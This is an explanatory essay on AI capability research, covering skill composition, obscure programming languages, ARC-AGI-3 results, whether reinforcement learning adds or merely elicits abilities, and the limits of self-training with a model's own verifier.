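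Shojaee and others at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew, even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle.

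Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had to write out every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked the models for short programs that would print the moves, they wrote correct ones.

Output limits don't explain all of the collapse, because some models were already failing at ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. But a model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete all 1,023 without an error only 36 percent of the time. So the experiment is better evidence that models make slips when writing out a long series of steps than that they don't understand the puzzle. Similarly, an agent that multiplies numbers by running Python will get the product right every time, but this doesn't show that the model itself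 has learned to multiply.

### Methods or answers?

To find the source of models' reasoning, Ruis and others estimated how strongly individual pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer.

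For simple mathematics questions, by contrast, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the answers to other questions that needed the same method. These documents usually demonstrated the method, in a formula or in code, and rarely contained the answer. The researchers could examine only a sample of the data, and their measure of influence is approximate. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that models can adapt, by learning a method from examples and applying it to new numbers.

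Models find it harder to combine methods they have only just seen. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used examples in the prompt to teach 12 open models made-up instructions. An asterisk before two words means the model should replace each with its opposite, so `* Dry Lie` becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means it should swap them. The correct answer to `* Rich Humble #` is therefore "Proud Poor".

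Showing the models more examples of the combined task helped, as one would expect. Showing them more examples of the separate tasks usually made them worse. For one Llama model with 13 billion parameters, raising the number of separate examples from 2 to 30 lowered average accuracy by 7.5 percent. The models tended to match the question to examples with one of the symbols and do only that task. They did better when Liu and colleagues rewrote the separate examples as combined ones with a step missing, which showed where each skill belonged. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. (Reinforcement learning can also teach composition, as the next section explains.)

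Examples seem to help most when they connect to something a model already knows. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Wang and others (2025) in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent in Pyth, a language derived from Python. When Sharma and Chopra tested languages that look nothing like Python, three solved examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, even with some of the best models of early 2026.

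### Programming languages that models have rarely seen

Those tests consisted of 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, in five obscure languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and its programs do arithmetic by adding or subtracting one at a time in a row of memory cells. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects are labelled "Python", 2,028 "Brainfuck" and 11 "Shakespeare".

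The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. No model solved more than about 11 percent of them in any of the obscure languages, even with the documentation in the prompt and several rounds of feedback. Sharma and Chopra took this as evidence that programming skill doesn't transfer well to unfamiliar languages.

A few months later, models scored much higher on the same problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as agents in four of the five languages. The agents could edit files, run their code any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 percent.

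The two papers together show how much GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck depended on the way it could work:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2.5% |
| Go through up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% |
| Run code freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 36% |
| Run code freely and write programs that generate Brainfuck | 99% |

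The last row shows the "metaprogramming" in the paper's title. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The generator could name memory cells and reuse working code, so the model no longer had to keep track of everything itself. Generators written in JavaScript worked almost as well as those in Python.

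The idea alone did little to help weaker models. When Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. When they also gave it a small library of Python tools for building generators, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. Even with the library, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7.

Metaprogramming arguably turns an unfamiliar problem back into a familiar one, since the agents did most of their reasoning in Python, as a sensible human programmer would. The result is therefore good evidence of composition. It is weaker evidence that models can become fluent in a new language, because GPT-5.4 still failed on nearly two thirds of the problems when it had to write the Brainfuck directly.

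Ordinary programming tests can hide these differences. On the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, Opus 4.6 scored 84.7 percent and Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9, but Kimi solved only 11.3 percent of the problems in the four obscure languages. A single LiveCodeBench score also doesn't show how a model did on problems released after its training.

### Games without instructions

The best-known tests of how models handle new problems are the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet started. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the third, which came out in March 2026, the model plays small video games without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, keeps some of the games hidden so that no one can memorise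 them.

People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The best language model at launch scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring is harsh, because it compares the number of actions the model took with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

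If a human needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. The models' failures were still real, not just a result of the strict scoring. Opus 4.6, using software that people had tailored to one game, scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

Some of the mistakes came directly from the training data. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models often mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one example from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. In another game, Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture.

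Two months after that analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the paint game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had the software summarise old material when the record became too long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general features that any customer can use and ARC Prize reports them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both set-ups.

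| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Keeping its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | |

According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for the last two models.

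Better models and better memory both contributed to this rise. The jump from 0.43 to 81.2 percent came under the standard set-up, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying every possible action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

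On ARC-AGI-2, an older set of grid puzzles, the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the winner a year earlier. One entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. Solving many of these puzzles therefore doesn't require a very large model or a vast collection of human writing.

### What still goes wrong

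Keeping a benchmark's games secret doesn't stop companies from training on similar ones. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

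Very deep composition also remains difficult. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2026 experiment by a different Liu and others, in which leading models had to recognise whether functions built by nesting simpler ones inside each other were convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. The models scored about 1.0, the maximum, when the functions had two layers, but about 0.2 when they had 100. This looks like the old problem with long multiplication at a much greater depth, so longer reasoning has probably raised the limit without removing it.

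Invention is the least tested of the four abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 games use only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, so a perfect score shows that a model can work out how familiar concepts fit together in a new game, but not that it could have invented quicksort before anyone else had. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 with tasks that require a new idea.

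## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

In the small open models that outside researchers can study, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The evidence that it adds abilities is weaker, and the best evidence comes from models that learn to combine skills they already have.

In board games, reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so everything it could do beyond following the rules came from reinforcement learning. A language model already has abilities from pretraining, which makes it much harder to tell where a particular ability came from.

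### One round of training

GRPO works in rounds, each with a batch of problems whose answers the builders know. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 128 problems per round and had the model write eight answers to each, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers would differ. A checker then gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the program turns each reward into a score, Â, by comparing it with the rest of the group. Finally, the program changes the model's parameters in the direction

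$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the change that would make answer y to problem x more likely, and the score sets how strongly the program makes or reverses that change. Every token in an answer gets the same score, even tokens in the bad steps of a correct answer. The program limits how much it rewards a change in any token's probability. The updated model writes new answers in the next round.

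| Correct answers out of eight | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A rare success gets a high score, so training can amplify it quickly, but the model has to succeed first. If all eight answers fail, the sum is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach.

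If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer is 0.8 percent. Even if training goes through the problem set ten times, the chance of getting at least one correct answer to that problem is under 8 percent.

Problems that the model always solves are just as useless. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 school competition problems. Within 50 steps, the model was solving more than half of them on every attempt, and that share later settled at around three quarters.

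This arithmetic doesn't rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning adds abilities. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems it sometimes solves might also enable it to solve a harder one that it couldn't solve before. Finding out whether this happens requires experiments.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, giving both up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For programming and problems with pictures, they started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128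 attempts.

The pattern became stronger with more training. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The evidence that training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't enlarge that set. After 150 training steps, the difference from the base model is under one point. When Yue and colleagues tried six versions of the training method, the results at 256 attempts per problem ranged from 2.1 points below the base model to 0.6 above it. On an easier test, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model.

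The results for individual problems also suggest that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a list of programming problems, the trained version solved one that the base model had not, but failed to solve four that the base model had.

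Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own likelier ones, which suggests that training selected them from what the base model would already write. The check covered only two problems, so it is more an illustration than a result.

Distillation gave a different result. A model of the same size, trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. The test can therefore detect new abilities.

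Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both helps and limits reinforcement learning. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from random output would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success common enough to learn from, but it also means that nearly everything the model tries during reinforcement learning resembles what the base model would already write.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems, taking its most likely answer to each. They found 29 problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each of these problems repeatedly, it solved 60 percent of them within four attempts and all 29 within 64.

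Du and colleagues also found that some of the apparent improvement had little to do with reasoning. In another small model, brief training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. Use of the format rose from 9.2 to 53.3 percent, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The patterns in the model's internal state that training strengthened most mainly concerned things like line breaks and mathematical notation. When they added those patterns to the base model without training it, 19.2 percent of its answers were correct and in the required format. The base model could often work out the answer already, but didn't present it in a way the grader would accept.

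### Better results without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likelier answers even more likely, it should be possible to get the same benefit without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed a method called power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (they used 4) and samples from the resulting distribution.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can start with step A or step B. Step A has a probability of 40 percent and leads to only one solution. Step B has a probability of 60 percent and leads to three solutions, each with a probability of 20 percent. The table compares the two methods when the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5:

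| Method | Chance of starting with A | Chance of starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Power sampling | 57% | 43% |

Low-temperature sampling favours B because B is the more likely first step. Power sampling in effect accounts for later steps, so it favours A, which leads to the most likely complete solution.

No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. After ten attempts, the model moves on to the next block. The method does not check whether an answer is right.

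On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a base model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling and 78.5 percent after GRPO. Power sampling raised the base model's score to 74.8 percent without further training, achieving 87 percent of GRPO's gain. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for GRPO, which had used only mathematics for training. But power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens per answer.

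Lowering the temperature alone raised the same model's MATH500 score to 69.0 percent, an increase about two thirds as large as the one from GRPO. Comparing a trained model with a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 can therefore greatly overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning.

### Borrowing a few tokens

Power sampling works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on them from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and with a larger model it did worse. Even on MATH500, it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models, partly because the baseline already used a temperature of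 0.6.

Long answers seem to be part of the problem. With power sampling, the share of answers that got stuck repeating themselves rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. Once a model has repeated a sentence a few times, another repetition is very likely, so a method that favors likely text can easily produce endless repetition. Reinforcement learning must therefore do more than make the base model's likely outputs even likelier.

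Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the trained model side by side. When both had the same most likely next token, the program sampled from the base model. When they differed, it used the trained model's most likely token. The models differed on only about 4 percent of tokens, yet the combination scored 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the trained model's gain, with an interval from 77 to 109 percent.

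The trained model started its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised its score to 13.2 percent and reproduced 35 percent of the trained model's gain. This share is rough, since the base model's own score varied by about 2 points between runs, and forcing it to start with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 percent. It's odd that a word with no mathematical content could help at all, but it presumably makes the model continue in the style of text where someone works carefully through a problem.

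The later tokens contributed more. With the same opening word, using the base model's top choice at each point of disagreement gave a score of 14.7 percent, compared with 18.4 percent for the trained model's top choice. In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had failed, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary words. Only a small share were words such as "Wait", which trained models often write before checking their work. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered its score to 4.5 percent, and doing so after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3 percent.

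The 4 percent figure doesn't mean that the base model already had 96 percent of the ability. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 percent is roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer. A weak chess player may win with a grandmaster's advice on a few critical moves without being able to find those moves alone. The borrowed tokens also made the answers almost twice as long as the base model's, so some of the gain came from longer reasoning.

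With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.6 percent for the base model and 61.4 percent for the trained model. Some of what the trained model had learned therefore helped solve more problems, but its lack of variety may have cancelled out this benefit when it was used alone. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never produce, and the combination's lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

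### Longer training and a teacher's help

Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early. Their results got worse with longer training, but other methods may avoid this. Du and colleagues cite ProRL, by Mingjie Liu and others (2025), as evidence that prolonged training can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. In Du and colleagues' own work, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy, regardless of format, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The model got better at finding the right answer, but this is a single-attempt score, so it can't show whether the model could already solve the additional problems some of the time.

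Cai and colleagues tried to address the problems that give no signal directly. They let the model try each training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many tries the first success took. They then chose ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Next, they trained the model with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to its level. They ran three rounds of this process, each starting with a new test of what the model could solve.

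Across five models, training on a teacher's solutions and then applying GRPO raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This large gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found can add abilities. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on those solutions, so it can't show how much the later GRPO contributed.

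Some of the baselines also look suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning scored zero on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and solved only 16.7 percent of the problems with 256. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably kept its scores below its actual ability. If so, training may have partly taught it to work within the set-up. The paper also counts 86 unsolved problems for another model, but its percentages imply 53.

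### Combining known skills

Reinforcement learning might also add abilities by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Suppose a model knows one rule that reverses a word and another that doubles its last letter. It might still have to learn how to apply one rule to the result of the other, and might then be able to chain five or six. Lifan Yuan and others (2025) studied this with invented rules for changing strings of letters. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the work, training on combinations gave the models new reasoning skills.

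Xu and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics by having a language model link existing problems together. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the linked version, X is this sum, Y is X − 6, and Y replaces a 1 in a second problem. The second problem's answer stays the same, so the checker still works, but a model now has to solve the first problem to find it.

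Models trained on pairs of linked problems became much better at chains of three. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 69 percent, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on the original problems. The largest improved from 58 to 78 percent. Training on two unlinked problems placed side by side worked less well than training on the originals, and giving the model the intermediate result removed the benefit. The model apparently had to practise finding a result and then using it.

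Linking problems together also made ones the model had already mastered useful for training again. Xu and colleagues took 7,200 problems that a partly trained model always solved. Training it further on these problems, with up to 32 answers sampled for each to find a mistake, raised its average score across six tests by only 0.4 points. Training it on linked versions of the problems raised the average by 2.7 points.

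But a model could reach these scores on chains of three without gaining a new ability. If it solves each link with a probability of 74 percent, it completes a chain of three about 40 percent of the time. Raising the probability for each link to 88.5 percent is enough to complete 69 percent of the chains. All the main results are for single attempts, so they can't show whether a model has learned to combine problems or has become more reliable at each part.

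This matters less in longer tasks. With the same two probabilities, a chain of 50 steps would succeed about once in 3.5 million attempts before the improvement and once in 450 after it. An efficiency gain on each step can therefore become a capability gain on the whole task at any realistic budget.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested combination more directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target number by using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with more. Within 32 attempts, the models solved 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number puzzles.

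Solving a longer puzzle might only require repeating a familiar method more times, so Park and colleagues also removed one form of solution, A/B + C, and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The trained model still learned to use these forms. The base model could write them but very rarely used them on puzzles where they gave the right answer, even with 512 times the budget used in training. Training had taught the model when to use a form it had never practised. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, though it covers only simple arithmetic puzzles.

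Some combinations remained difficult, such as making 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, where the solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). Park and colleagues think such forms are hard because the model has to commit to "6 ÷" before it writes the complicated part. When their smallest model gave an answer of this shape, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when the division had two numbers on each side. Park and colleagues criticise Yuan and others' work for treating combination as a simple chain, which hides these differences.

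### Agents that search for information

For models that use tools, Zhai and colleagues found the opposite of the usual pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model in one attempt, scoring 33.5 percent against 36.3 percent. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved.

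Six changes is a very small sample. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time. The mathematics control, for which the model had no relevant training, also had six changes, three in each direction. Changes on questions that needed two unrelated searches split five to one as well, and pooling both kinds of question lowers the probability to about 4 percent. But a second version of the training, with a small bonus for exploring, gained four of the dependent questions and lost three. The result may not hold if the experiment is repeated.

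The contrast with supervised training is statistically stronger. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems. On the dependent questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the supervised model couldn't, and the supervised model solved one that the other couldn't. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

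But half of this gap arose because supervised training reduced the number of solved questions to 73, four fewer than the base model solved. It also made the model repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The nine-to-one split is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety better than supervised training on 200 demonstrations does, but weaker evidence that it added abilities.

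Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also closer than their conclusion is to the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. They think training made the model more likely to use strategies that the base model already used sometimes, and mainly improved how the model reasoned about what it found.

### Lucky guesses and limited attempts

Giving a model many attempts can make it look more capable than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. Lucky guesses help base models more than trained ones because base models' answers vary more. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, and the trained model gave 8.0.

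Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions. Among the hardest school problems that each model had solved, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case. Luck therefore explains some of the successes, but it seems to have helped both models about equally. The base models also caught up in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

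Even 1,024 attempts can miss a solution that a model rarely produces. If only the trained model solves a problem, the base model may also be able to solve it, but too rarely for a solution to appear. Training may also have made some solutions rarer, so that the model appears to have lost the ability to solve problems it can still solve occasionally.

The benefit of training may be clearer when measured by how many more attempts the base model needs to match the trained one. In a larger run of the AIME experiment, the trained model solved 19.8 percent of the problems in one attempt, and the base model needed four attempts to solve about as many. The trained model's score with 64 attempts matched the base model's with about 128, and by 256 attempts the trained model had no advantage. Its answers were also twice as long, so training reduced the number of tokens needed for the same score by at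 most about half. This comparison applies only when someone can recognise the right answer among several. Otherwise, doubling the single-attempt score is worth much more.

### Much larger training runs

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, and from short training runs on a single kind of task. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues in the table above, the model wrote about 460,000 answers. AlphaProof's hundred million practice proofs were more than 200 times as many, and the largest laboratories now spend far more than any of these studies cost.

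Scale could help reinforcement learning add abilities, because more practice gives rare successes more chances to occur and a stronger base model has more skills to combine. But long training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, as it did in experiments by Yue and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't compare the two.

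## Can a model improve by training on its own output?

A model can gain new abilities by training on its own output if an outside check separates the good output from the bad and the practice problems stay slightly harder than those it can already solve. If the model alone checks its output, it usually becomes more reliable for a few rounds and then stops improving. If nothing checks the output, the model tends to get worse.

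### What the rules of a game provide

Board games are the clearest success. AlphaGo learned from human games before it practised against itself, while AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from the rules alone. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is likely to win. A search then follows the suggested moves several turns ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the final results. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds better moves.

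*If Anyone Builds It* concludes from this history that human data matters less than a system's design and the computation available to it. That is true of Go, but Go has advantages that ordinary text lacks. Its rules determine the winner of every finished game, so a program can judge its own play easily and without error. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of equal strength. Everything there is to learn about Go follows from the rules, so the data-processing inequality is no obstacle. With ordinary text, a model can write many essays on the causes of the First World War, but no program can determine which is best.

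### Generate, judge, keep, retrain

Self-training applies the same idea to language models. The model writes many answers and trains on the ones that pass a check, and the new version then writes the next batch. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives the example of STaR, in which a model writes worked solutions and trains on those that reach the known answer.

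Some training loops called "self-improvement" get a lot of outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and reuses each round's results in the next. This definition allows outside programs to check answers and even allows stronger models to act as teachers.

Suppose a model has no such help. It answers 100 questions, gets 40 right, and then judges its own answers, accepting 36 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 48 answers it keeps, 75 percent are correct, so a new version that reproduces them exactly is right 75 percent of the time. But the new version has learned only from answers the old one accepted, so if its judgement hasn't changed, it accepts everything it writes. The next round's training data are also 75 percent correct, and the improvement stops.

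Song and others (2025) called the quantity that drives this loop the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy of the accepted answers}-\text{accuracy of all answers}$$

In the example, the gap is 35 points in the first round and zero in the second. A model that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would have no gap even in the first round, however strict it was.

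Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) explain in *The Future of Facts* why a model might be better at judging answers than producing them. Some problems, such as factoring a large number, are much easier to check than to solve. Facts can be easier to recognise than to recall, because "Is Paris the capital of France?" needs only a yes or no. A model, like a person, can also recognise better writing than it can produce.

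Davidson and colleagues studied the gap between recognising facts and recalling them by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. With more training the gap usually closed, though one small model kept it throughout. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to recall the answers faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers replaced some answers with new ones, the models gave the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct, so a model judging its own training data this way couldn't remove the outdated answers.

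Models also judge answers poorly when style is a misleading guide to quality. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead the judge. The models picked the better answer between 36 and 54 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. With a written list of criteria, they picked it between 64 and 84 percent of the time.

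### How the gains level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the loop with a pair of equations. They treat the model as a solver, which writes answers, and as a verifier, which picks the best of several. The variables U with subscripts s and v measure how uncertain the model is about the answers it writes and the answers it picks, so lower is better. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap G between them:

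$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b),\qquad G=U_s-U_v$$

Here t is the amount of training, and the other letters are constants that depend on the model. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β. The solution is an exponential curve that flattens out at a limit:

$$U_s(t)=U_{s,\infty}+(U_{s,0}-U_{s,\infty})\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

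Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, b is zero, and α is twice β. The solver then falls twice as fast as the verifier, and improvement ends when they meet at 0.2. If the verifier didn't improve at all, the solver would stop at 0.6. A model that trains on its own judgements can therefore end up better than its original verifier, but only if the verifier also improves.

In tests on small models, the curve fitted ten rounds of training well. But Sun and colleagues chose the equations to match the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how networks learn. Many processes with diminishing returns would look similar over ten rounds, so the fit supports the claim that gains level off more strongly than it supports this explanation of why. The equations track the model's confidence, which can rise even when its answers are wrong, although accuracy also rose in these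 experiments.

Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the answers the model had picked with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Their equations predict that the total amount of outside data matters but the timing hardly does. These are the accuracies on the problems used for training:

| Training | Phi-4-mini, competition problems | Llama-3.2-3B, competition problems | Llama-3.2-3B, school problems |
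|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| Own judgement only | 45.1% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| Outside answers in the first round | 46.3% | 53.5% | 88.3% |
| Outside answers spread evenly | 46.6% | 52.7% | 88.2% |
| Outside answers in the eighth round | 45.8% | 51.3% | 87.2% |

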